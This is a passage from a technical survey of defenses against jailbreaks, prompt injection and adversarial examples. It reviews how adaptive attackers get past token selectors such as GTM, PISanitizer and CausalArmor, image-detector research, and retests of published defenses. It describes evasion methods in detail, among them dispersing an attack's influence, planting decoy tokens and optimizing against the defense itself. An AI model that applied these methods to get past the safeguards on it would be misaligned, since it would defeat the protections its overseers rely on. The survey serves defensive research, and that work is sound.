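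*Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) finds that a test based on the largest value works well when signals are few and strong, while a test that sums squared values has more power when they are many and weak. In simulations, a combination of the two did well across the whole range. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) likewise suggests that the summing test is best only when signals are fairly numerous. The border is very roughly √n signals, which is 20 in a text of 400 tokens. An attacker who moves from five tokens to forty crosses it, and a selector that looks for single high scores is then no longer suitable.

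These tests show that a signal is present somewhere, but a gated defense also has to select which tokens to change. If only the sum over a whole document looks suspicious, the defender has to block the document or alter much of it, and loses the benefit of selectivity. Real scores also tend to rise and fall together in neighboring words, which makes sums noisier than in the calculation. Eshraghi and colleagues apply the same approach to a reply in progress, using a running average.

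### When evasion defeats itself

Dispersal works in the example because the attacker can lower every score without lowering the total effect. Evasion would fail if every input with enough effect to do harm triggered the selector. To prevent the harm, the intervention would then have to remove enough of that effect. A correlation between scores and effects in ordinary attacks isn't sufficient, because an attacker who can choose the input needs only one harmful input that the selector misses.

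*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this condition for image classifiers attacked with a patch, a small region whose pixels the attacker can change at will. Its classifier examines small regions of the image separately and adds up their evidence for each possible label. Suppose each of 100 regions contributes one unit of evidence for the correct label, and a patch can affect four of them. To outweigh the other 96 regions, the patch must produce more than 24 units for a wrong label in each of its four. The defense detects and masks values that large. A patch that produces ordinary values escapes masking but does not change the answer.

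The selector's score here is the same evidence that decides the output, so the attacker can't lower the score without losing influence over the output. But the proof assumes a single connected patch of known maximum size. If the attacker in the example could reach 60 regions, one unit in each would be enough to win, and no region would look unusual.

The classifier must also keep the patch's influence local. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each local feature depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels. A patch covering 3 percent of an image made a further 24.5 percent of its local predictions wrong on average, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9 percent of images. A network with areas of 17 by 17 pixels limits the patch's influence, but it is only about as accurate as AlexNet, a much older network. Language models are far from meeting these requirements, because attention lets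 one token affect all later ones and a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt.

A defense for language models can come closer to the condition by measuring the effect of a piece of text directly. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this when an agent is about to take a sensitive action Y, such as sending a message or writing a file. A smaller model computes how likely the action is in the full context C, and again after removing the user's request or one of the tool outputs. The score of the removed text X is

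Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

If an action has probability 0.9 with a certain web page in the context and 0.009 without it, the page's score is log 100, or about 4.6. The defense adjusts scores for the length of the action, then flags any tool output whose score is higher than the user request's score minus a chosen margin. Another model then removes the instructions from the flagged text. In tests on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, almost no attacks succeeded.

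When an attack sits in a single tool output, this score is close to the effect itself. But the smaller model may react differently from the agent's own model, although Kim and colleagues cite evidence that such scores transfer well. Also, if either of two documents is enough to cause the action, removing just one changes little, so both get low scores. Comparing their scores with that of the user's request limits this problem, because the request also scores near zero during a successful attack.

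Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk. If an agent takes T steps and M malicious actions are available, the probability that it ever takes one is at most

T · M · exp(−(β + γ)).

Here β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action, in log-probability, when it sees no untrusted text, and γ is how much more the sanitized text supports the right action than any malicious one. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β = γ = 5, the bound is 0.23 percent. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, which in practice means that the selector flagged the text responsible for the attack. If the selector missed that text and γ were −5, the bound would be 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound therefore limits the harm only from attacks the selector catches, and doesn't measure how often it catches them.

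### PISanitizer's dilemma for the attacker

*PISanitizer* argues that its design puts attackers in a dilemma, because a more effective injection is more likely to be deleted. The argument assumes that the sanitizing model will follow any instruction the main model would follow, and that a model attends strongly to the tokens of an instruction it follows.

An attacker can lower the score without weakening the effect only if at least one of the two assumptions fails. The first can fail because the main model and the sanitizing model may be different, and they read the text under different prompts. The harm depends on what the main model does while working on the user's task, whereas the score depends on what the sanitizing model does when told to obey everything. An attacker can therefore look for text that affects only the main model. The second assumption can fail because attention is an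 imperfect measure of influence.

The designers tested six adaptive attacks. Between 35 and 82 percent of attempts succeeded without the defense, and at most 4 percent with it. When the researchers searched for an injection that was both effective and inconspicuous, they found that the two goals could conflict, as the dilemma predicts. However, a failed search shows only that this method found no exception.

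Geng and colleagues later found many exceptions with an attack that adapts to each defense using only the defense's visible behavior. It succeeded 99 percent of the time against the unprotected model and 86 percent of the time against PISanitizer, compared with 4 percent for the static combined attack and 11 percent for the static direct attack. If deletion always stops an attack and missed attacks succeed as often as they would without a defense, the catch-and-miss formula implies that PISanitizer caught about 94 percent of the combined attacks, 80 percent of the direct ones and 13 percent of the adaptive ones. The last figure is rough because the adaptive attack produced different texts for the protected and unprotected models. Still, the adaptive attack evaded detection with little loss of effect, so the dilemma describes ordinary injections well but does not constrain attackers who adapt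 to the defense.

### What GTM's theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for GTM. Let L be the attacker's loss, −log P(target text), which is low when the model is likely to write what the attacker wants. The theorem concerns the gradient of L with respect to the embedding eⱼ of image token j:

‖∇L‖ = C·sⱼ + O(ε).

In this equation, sⱼ is GTM's score, C is a positive constant shared by all tokens, and O(ε) is an error that shrinks with the size ε of the attacker's change to the image. If the error is small enough, GTM ranks tokens in the same order as the attacker's loss would.

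The proof uses h₁, the activation from which the model predicts its first output token. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the later target tokens with respect to h₁. When an image token changes, h₁ moves, and the loss changes according to how far h₁ moves along g. GTM's score measures the change in h₁'s length, so it reflects only movement along h₁'s own direction. The two measures give the same ranking if g and h₁ point the same way, so the proof assumes that they do, along with several other assumptions.

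| Assumption | Can an attacker violate it? |
|---|---|
| On the clean image the model is almost certain of its first token, and the target text begins with that token | Yes, by choosing another target |
| The attack changes the image embeddings only slightly | Yes, if nobody will notice a larger change |
| The model's probabilities vary smoothly and almost linearly near the attacked image | Perhaps, by finding an image where they don't |
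| g points in the direction of h₁ | Perhaps, by finding an image where it doesn't |
| The attack succeeds | No, since the attack would then be useless |

Violating an assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily defeat GTM. Attackers would do worse by choosing a different first token, because GTM stopped nearly all such attacks but only about three quarters of those the theorem covers. Large changes to the image didn't help static attacks either. At most 0.91 percent succeeded in the main tests, even with no limit on the change.

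The smoothness assumption is more doubtful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring inputs, describes attacks on networks built from simple units called ReLUs, in which a tiny change to an input could greatly alter the gradient scores while barely affecting the prediction. The output of such a network is like a surface made of flat panels. Crossing an edge between panels hardly changes the height, but it can abruptly change the slope, which is what gradient scores measure. Because these results concern other networks and scores, they are a reason to doubt the assumption for GTM but don't disprove it.

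The assumption that g points along h₁ has the least support, because the proof doesn't justify it. Suppose h₁ = (1, 0) and the attacker's loss depends only on the second coordinate. Changing image token A moves h₁ to (1.1, 0), which lengthens it by 10 percent but leaves the loss unchanged. Changing token B moves it to (1, 0.1), which changes the loss but lengthens h₁ by only 0.5 percent. GTM would mask A and keep B. An attacker with access to the model can compute g and h₁ and compare their directions.

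Even if every assumption holds, the theorem links GTM's score only to the gradient of the loss, which imperfectly predicts the effect of masking. Also, when the model is almost certain to write the target text, the loss is nearly flat, so every token's gradient is close to zero and the error term can determine the ranking.

More importantly, the theorem covers how tokens are ranked, not how much of the attack's effect the top 5 percent carry. In the dispersal example, the selector ranks tokens perfectly, but the attack still keeps 17.5 of its 20 units. The argument for GTM therefore depends on the observation that adversarial images concentrate their effect in a few tokens, which an attacker may be able to change.

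### Making harmless tokens score high

An attacker can also raise the scores of harmless tokens. Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, did this to selectors that save computation by dropping unimportant image tokens. With small changes to the images, they raised the share of tokens kept while barely affecting the classifier's accuracy:

| Selector | Tokens kept, clean images | Tokens kept, attacked images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
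|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 54% | 88% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| AdaViT | 53% | 75% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| A-ViT | 72% | 100% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The results show that an attacker can change token scores a great deal while barely changing the model's answers, although these selectors are not themselves defenses. A-ViT was the easiest to fool, which Yehezkel and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a single neuron for each decision. Attacks on one selector mostly did not transfer well to another, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which selector is in use.

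Harmless tokens with high scores can fill the k slots in top-k selection. Suppose an attack consists of five tokens with an influence score of 4 each, and the attacker adds five harmless tokens that score 5 each. Top-5 masking removes the harmless tokens and leaves the attack intact. This can happen even when scores are based on influence, as in Token Highlighter and GTM, because a token that affects the reply in a way unrelated to the attack can take the place of one that matters to it.

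PISanitizer also limits its interventions. It runs at most five rounds, and each round deletes at most one group of tokens, so a text with more than five suspicious groups could in principle keep some of them. In the paper's own tests, repeated injections had an attack success rate of 4 percent, but those tests used fewer than five copies.

Yehezkel and colleagues recommend a cap for their selectors, and on ATS it brought the computation needed to process an attacked image almost back to normal. In a gated defense, a cap limits how much harmless text the selector can damage, but it also lets the attacker work out how many decoys are needed.

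Threshold selection avoids this problem because it doesn't limit masking to a fixed number of tokens. It would mask all ten tokens in the example. However, an attacker can make the defense delete text the user needs. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can exploit false alarms to make safeguards block legitimate requests.

The damage depends on what the defense deletes around a flagged token. With SPILLWAY's sanitizer, one planted clause near the top of a page of customer reviews could hide all the reviews below it. With SONAR, two planted sentences could remove the reviews between them. CommandSans confines most of the loss to the attacker's own text, unless that text changes how the tagger labels the surrounding words.

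## What research on adversarial-example detectors found

Researchers studying image classifiers faced evasion years before anyone built token-level defenses for language models. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. If a classifier f labels image x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) is wrong and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small ε. Distance can mean the largest change to any pixel, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes, known as L2 distance. A common limit on the largest change is 8/255, which means no color value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People rarely notice changes this small.

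Classifiers that label adversarial images correctly proved hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect the images instead. A detector computes a score D(x), and the system refuses to classify any input whose score passes a threshold. The detector is a selector that makes one decision for the whole image. An attacker has to find an image x′ that fools the classifier and keep D(x′) from passing the threshold.

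### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the color photographs of CIFAR-10. In the first, static test, they attacked the unprotected classifier and counted how many of the resulting images each detector caught. They then added the detector to the attack's objective, so that an image counted as a success only if the classifier mislabeled it and the detector accepted it as normal.

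An attacker who is allowed to change an image without limit will always succeed eventually, so Carlini and Wagner also measured the average size of the changes. A useful detector would force the attacker to make visible changes.

Several of the defenses use principal component analysis, which represents each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The figures below are for MNIST unless noted. The last column compares the size of the changes with those that fool an unprotected classifier.

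| What the defense measures or does | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" label to the classifier's choices | Catches 98.5% | Always succeeds, changes 10% larger |
| Trains a second network to recognize attacked images | Catches 98% | Always succeeds, changes about 10% larger |
| Trains a network on the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, changes 34% larger |
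| Measures how much an image uses the least important patterns | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Shows the classifier only the most important patterns | | Succeeds more easily than against an ordinary unprotected network |
| Looks for unusual patterns in the inner layers | First stage catches 62%, with 37% false alarms | No test needed |
| Compares two batches of images statistically | Finds no difference with 100 images | No test needed |
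| Measures how typical the last inner layer's values are | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds, changes 86% larger |
| Measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are off | Catches 75% | Succeeds 98% of the time, changes 80% larger |
| Blurs the image | Corrects 80% of the weaker attacks | Succeeds, changes no larger |

Many of the defenses did worse than reported, even against attackers unaware of them, because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. The network that reads inner layers caught 99 percent of images from simpler attacks but only 81 percent from the stronger one, and it raised far more false alarms.

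The fourth defense in the table shows how a detector can work for the wrong reason. Attacked MNIST digits used the least important patterns more than normal digits did. But those patterns consist mainly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, and the standard attacks happened to brighten them slightly. An attacker doesn't need to change the border, so the detector was relying on a side effect of existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, where borders have no such regularity, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between attacked and normal images in their use of these patterns.

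Randomly switching off parts of the network was the most effective defense. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. They would have reported a working detector if they had stopped there, but they traced the failure to a poorly chosen objective, corrected it and then succeeded 98 percent of the time.

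Keeping a detector's weights secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner gave half of the training data to the attacker and half to the defender, and had the attacker develop images against a copy of the defense. Against the first defense in the table, 98 percent of these images worked on the real system, with changes only 4 percent larger than those needed to attack an unprotected classifier in the same way. They concluded that researchers knew of no property that inherently separates adversarial images from normal ones.

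### Defenses that only hide the gradient

Over the following year, more designers began testing their defenses against strong attacks that follow the model's gradient in many small steps, and the defenses seemed to hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many of these defenses only made the gradient useless. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attack could no longer find them.

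A defense that rounds its input can make the model's output change in steps, like a staircase. Each step is flat, so an attack that follows only the local slope can't tell which way to go, even though the stairs lead down. A defense can also make the gradient random, or run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven hid their gradients in one of these ways. The researchers' new attacks overcame six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, which creates steps. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. Athalye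 and colleagues reduced that to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone, one of the two defenses that did not hide their gradients, kept 47 percent accuracy under the same limit, so the extra component made the model less secure.

The gates of a token-level defense are also step functions. A tiny change to the input almost never flips a gate, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives a standard gradient attack on the whole system no information about how to avoid selection. If the attack fails, the reason may be the missing gradient rather than the quality of the selector.

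### Why randomness offers limited protection

Two of the nine defenses relied mainly on randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and the other switched off random neurons in each layer. The gradient for one random draw provides little information about the next. The paper that proposed the resizing defense described an attack that accounts for many draws as computationally impossible.

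An attacker doesn't need to predict the draw, though, only to find an input that works on average. If r is the random choice and L is the attacker's objective, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(x, rᵢ).

The random errors in the n draws partly cancel, and the remaining noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Noise that is five times as strong as the signal in a single draw is half as strong as the signal after 100 draws. Athalye and colleagues used this principle to reduce the resizing defense's accuracy from 32.8 percent to 0, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random runs. By the same criterion, the accuracy of the defense that switches off random neurons fell below 10 percent.

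A defense that picks tokens at random, like the coin-flip gates Eshraghi and colleagues studied for steering, has the same weakness, because the attacker can look for an attack that works against most picks. That attack does have to be stronger. In the earlier example, where an attack works if its tokens' influences add up to at least 10, masking a random half of the tokens leaves about half the total, so the attacker needs a total of about 20. The attacker can also retry. An attack that works in one run out of ten has an 88 percent chance of working at least once in 20 tries.

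### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noted in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defenses from major conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. The table shows accuracy under attack for five systems from four of those defenses.

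| Defense | Designers' result | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the k largest values in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combines networks trained to make different mistakes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Combines networks whose outputs form an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Checks an ordinary classifier with one detector per class | 30% | 11% |
| Uses the detectors themselves as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

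The first defense resembles top-k selection. It sets all but the k largest values in a layer to zero, a rule its designers chose to make the gradient useless. A small change to the input can push one value out of the top k and another in, so the network's output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over many nearby inputs, and their attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. The result shows that the jumps themselves offer no security, though it doesn't show that every top-k rule is insecure.

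One of the thirteen detectors added random noise to an image and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4 percent of attacks. Standard attacks produce images either so close to the border between two classes that noise easily changes their label, or so far beyond it that the classifier is abnormally confident. The detector flagged both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues produced adversarial images with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise, and the detector flagged none.

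Another detector checked for both extremes, rejecting an image if noise changed the prediction or if the image was too hard to push into another class. Its designers assumed that no adversarial image could pass both tests, because an image that was stable under noise seemingly could not also be close to a border. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that passed both, and accuracy fell to 0 with no detections. PISanitizer relies on a similar argument, that an effective injection must attract attention, and Geng and colleagues later weakened it by finding exceptions.

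The per-class detectors in the last two rows came closest to withstanding attack. Tramèr and colleagues had expected them to succeed because the design was simple and the designers' adaptive test seemed sensible. But the attack in that test tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when it only had to satisfy the one for the class the classifier had chosen, so it wasted part of its limited changes. Correcting this lowered accuracy substantially, but the better version kept 37 percent accuracy, somewhat less than adversarial training alone achieves.

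### What a sound test requires

These studies produced fairly consistent rules. A designer should state what the attacker knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows the defense. Athalye and colleagues advise against artificially limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They also recommend scoring each input by the best of several attacks. If one attack works on half the inputs and a second works on the other half, the average success rate is 50 percent, but an attacker who can try both always succeeds.

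Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting false alarms as well as detections, because a single accuracy figure can hide a useless detector. They suggest giving at least the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of normal inputs. The border pixels of MNIST show why they also ask for tests on more than one dataset. They ask for public code too, which seven of the ten defenses they studied lacked even after they requested it from the designers.

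Some results suggest that the attack is at fault and not that the defense is strong. Athalye and colleagues list five:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step beats one that takes many | More steps should do at least as well |
| Attackers without access to the model beat those with full access | Full access includes everything the others can do |
| An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails | It could replace the whole input |
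| Random changes succeed where a directed attack fails | A directed attack should find those inputs first |
| Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate | The larger range contains the smaller one |

The defense that turned pixels into zeros and ones had shown one of these signs in its designers' own tests. Attacks built on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67 percent, while attacks with full access to the defended model lowered it only to 80 percent.

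GTM stopped nearly all static attacks even when they could change the image without limit, which resembles the third sign. An attacker with the same freedom who targets the defense should succeed much more often.

Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack's objective should be consistent, so that a better score always brings the attack closer to success. They also recommend keeping attacks as simple as possible, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail. One detector's designers combined four goals in a single attack objective, and the attack probably optimized mainly the first.

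None of these rules can be applied mechanically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says the items in its checklist of common mistakes are neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns against following them without thinking about the particular defense. Automated tools have the same limit. AutoAttack, the best such tool in 2020, covered four of the thirteen defenses, and against two of them it succeeded only partly where Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. They explain this with an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Surviving an attack designed for a different defense is therefore little evidence of security.

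### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Detectors kept failing, but many researchers still considered detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly, since a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is only slightly easier.

Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε around an image x. This means that it labels x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the classifier follows two steps:

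1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, look for any accepted image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ and return its label.

If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, then x lies within ε/2 of x̂. The detector accepts x, so the search in step 2 always finds an image. The search may return a different image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance of x, the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the returned label is correct. The same reasoning covers any x̂ that the detector accepts in step 1.

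Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If 110 arrives, the receiver knows there was an error, whether one digit of 111 changed or two digits of 000 did. The code can therefore detect up to two errors, but it can correct only one. A receiver who assumes the fewest errors will read 110 as 1, which is wrong if the sender transmitted 000.

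A gated defense resembles the receiver who tries to correct the message, because it doesn't reject the input and the model still has to give a good answer after the intervention. If the receiver knew that the first two digits of 110 were damaged, they could ignore them and read the third digit correctly. So the hard part is finding the damaged positions, which is the selector's task.

The theorem can also be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Tramèr worked out what classifier each of 14 published detectors implied and compared it with the best classifiers known at the time. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far better. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly achieved 75 percent accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy up to 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30 percent. Another detector's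 designers reported strong results on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace a digit with a genuine image of another one. Tramèr thinks it more likely that these designers tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak than that they had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

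Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37 percent for changes of up to 8/255.

Step 2 of the proof can require an impossibly long search, so the classifier it constructs is not practical. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a fast robust detector is easier to build than a fast robust classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to hold back robust classifiers. Nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make classifiers more robust, so a detector that implied a way to do so would still be surprising.

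The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which patch size does not. Putting one small patch in the left corner of an image and another in the right corner takes two small steps, but no single small patch covers both changes. The number of tokens that differ between two prompts of equal length does obey the inequality, so the proof could apply to an attacker who may replace only a few tokens of a known text. It doesn't apply to a jailbreaker who writes the whole prompt, because there is no original prompt to stay close to.

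### Defenses that found and removed a patch

Defenses against patch attacks are the closest precedent for token-level defenses because they try to find the region of an image that the attacker changed and neutralize only that region.

Two early defenses differed in their selectors and interventions. Digital watermarking, which Hayes proposed in 2018, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss for each pixel, looks for dense clusters of large values and masks them. GTM uses a related kind of score and the same kind of intervention on image tokens. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) instead looks for regions where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to in adversarial patches. If g(x) measures this sharpness at each pixel, the defense replaces the image x with

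x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ·g(x)),

where λ sets the strength and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Like Token Highlighter, it shrinks what it selects without erasing it.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, tested both defenses on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They largely reproduced the designers' results when they used an attack that ignores the defense. They then included the defense in the attack. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

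| Defense | Patch size in pixels | Attack ignores the defense | Attack includes the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Smoothing | 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% |
| Smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Masking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Masking | 52 × 52 | 49% | 8% |
| Masking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

The smallest patch covers about 2 percent of the image, and the attacker could place patches only in the corners, so the attacker was not especially powerful. The smoothing defense's designers had also reported that it withstood one of the attack techniques that Athalye and colleagues developed for hidden gradients. Chiang and colleagues did not need that technique, because the smoothing step provided enough information for their attack to succeed even though parts of the defense have no useful gradient.

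Their results don't show whether the informed patches escaped selection or still worked after the intervention, the two kinds of failure in the catch-and-miss formula. Either failure has the same outcome for users of the defense. The masking defense also reduced accuracy on normal images. Chiang and colleagues reported a drop of 12 percent, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* reported a drop of 22.8 percent in its comparison.

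The failure led some researchers to seek provable guarantees. Chiang and colleagues built the first patch defense with a provable lower limit on accuracy, and PatchGuard later proved such a limit for masking under restrictive conditions. Others continued to improve detection. *Jujutsu* (2021), for example, detects a patch and then reduces its effect, and reports very few false alarms.

Nobody has solved the wider problem of defending image models against adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training among the few defenses that still hold up in adaptive tests, but notes that it is impractical for large models, lowers accuracy on normal images and protects only against the kind of change used in training. Defenses with guarantees require much more computation and typically cover only changes smaller than ones people fail to notice.

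### Language-model defenses face the same test

Designers of language-model defenses mostly went back to static tests, which replay fixed collections of old jailbreaks and injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table includes the defenses for which the paper gives a clear earlier figure, along with the four filters that classify whole texts.

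| Defense | What it does | ASR, earlier static test | ASR, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | about 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | | 71% |

The tests used different benchmarks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defenses. The attackers in these tests also had ample computing resources, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the four filters, but its attack success rate was still about three times what Geng and colleagues measured with static attacks on another model.

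In one case, attacks worked better when they used knowledge of the defense. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Attacks against it succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent with it.

None of the twelve defenses selects individual tokens to mask or steer, so these results are only indirect evidence about gated defenses. They show, however, that testing is harder for text than for images. Gradient attacks reliably expose weak image classifiers, but they are still unreliable on language models, where small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues therefore also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Their automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A designer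 who relied on the automated search alone would have counted the other 31 percent as secure.

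## Attackers who know the selector

The direct evidence on token selectors and gates comes from a few small tests, most of which designers ran on their own defenses. Attackers who knew the defense gained almost nothing in some tests, but in another, an attacker who saw only the defended system's behavior got past it most of the time. Much of this difference seems to come from how good the attacks were.

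### Spreading an attack past GTM

The clearest test is of GTM, which masks the 5 percent of image tokens that most influence the model's first output token. Zhang and colleagues gave an attacker complete knowledge of the defense, so the attacker could compute every token's score and predict which tokens GTM would mask. The attacker then tried to make jailbreak images that still worked.

Two of the attacks made progress. The dispersal attack was penalized for concentrating influence in the tokens that GTM would mask, which pushed it to spread influence more widely. Its reported results are for the most successful of several penalty sizes. The other attack included GTM in its optimization, so it improved the image based on how well it worked after masking. Each attack had 1,000 steps. The table shows ASR in percent for two limits on how much the attacker could change any color value.

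| Largest change | No defense | GTM, static attack | GTM, dispersal attack | GTM, attack with GTM built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73 | 0.91 | 4.55 | 19.09 |
| 64/256 | 68.18 | 0.00 | 26.36 | 31.82 |

The percentages are consistent with 110 attempts per cell. At the larger limit, the static attack never succeeded, the dispersal attack succeeded 29 times, and the attack with GTM built in succeeded 35 times. Without GTM, 75 attempts succeeded, so the defense still stopped many attacks. But an informed attacker succeeded nearly half as often as with no defense, although the static test had suggested that the attacker would never succeed.

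The dispersal result suggests that the concentration GTM relies on arises partly because ordinary attacks aren't penalized for concentrating their influence. Dispersal also worked much better at the larger limit. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an attack with more total influence is easier to spread out, although the undefended success rates don't show that the attack was stronger at that limit. Zhang and colleagues report only success rates for these attacks, so it is unclear whether the influence spread out or GTM masked the wrong tokens.

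The attack with GTM built in did better at both limits. It searched only for images that survived masking, without an explicit goal of lowering any score. A designer who tests only whether attackers can lower the scores may therefore underestimate the attackers.

### Reasons to suspect the attacks on GTM

A third attack replaced GTM's all-or-nothing masking with a gradual version, which should have given the attacker a more useful gradient, but it had made no meaningful progress after 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient from the masking step conflicted with the gradient that makes the attack work.

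That failure is weak evidence that the defense is robust. The attack with GTM built in had already found images that got past the defense, so the failed attack missed images that exist. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on one image detector also failed until they corrected its objective.

The undefended success rates give another reason for doubt. They fell from 82.73 to 68.18 percent when the attacker was allowed larger changes, although every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as one sign that an attack is working badly. The attack may instead have worked properly but used the extra room to fit each image too closely to the requests it was developed on, which were different from the ones used for testing. Either way, a better attack at the larger limit should reach at least 82.73 percent without a defense, and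 it might also do better against GTM.

Zhang and colleagues report results at only one budget, 1,000 steps, for the two attacks that worked, so it is unclear whether success was still rising at the last step. If it was, the reported figures understate the risk, but if it had leveled off well before then, more computing time would not help the attacker much.

An attacker can also try more than one image. At the larger limit, trying both the dispersal attack and the attack with GTM built in would succeed on between 31.82 and 58.18 percent of requests. The lower figure applies if every success of the weaker attack is also a success of the stronger one, and the higher figure (26.36 + 31.82) applies if the two attacks succeed on entirely different requests.

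The informed attackers were also limited in how much they could change the image, while static attackers in other tests of GTM were not. For these reasons, 31.82 percent is better treated as a minimum for what an informed attacker can achieve than as an estimate.

### Gates that decide once per prompt

A gate that makes one decision for a whole prompt is simpler to study than a token selector because an attacker has only one score to lower. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built such a gate for several kinds of language model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. The defense applies a linear classifier to the model's activations once. If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, the defense steers the entire reply toward refusal. They chose not to gate each token separately because the tokens of a reply to a flagged prompt also look harmful, so the gate would keep triggering and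 push every such reply toward refusal.

The main test model was Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running internal state instead of using attention. On this model, the gate remained effective against an attacker who optimized prompts against it. The classifier fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack success rate was 1.0 percent, compared with 15.0 percent without the defense.

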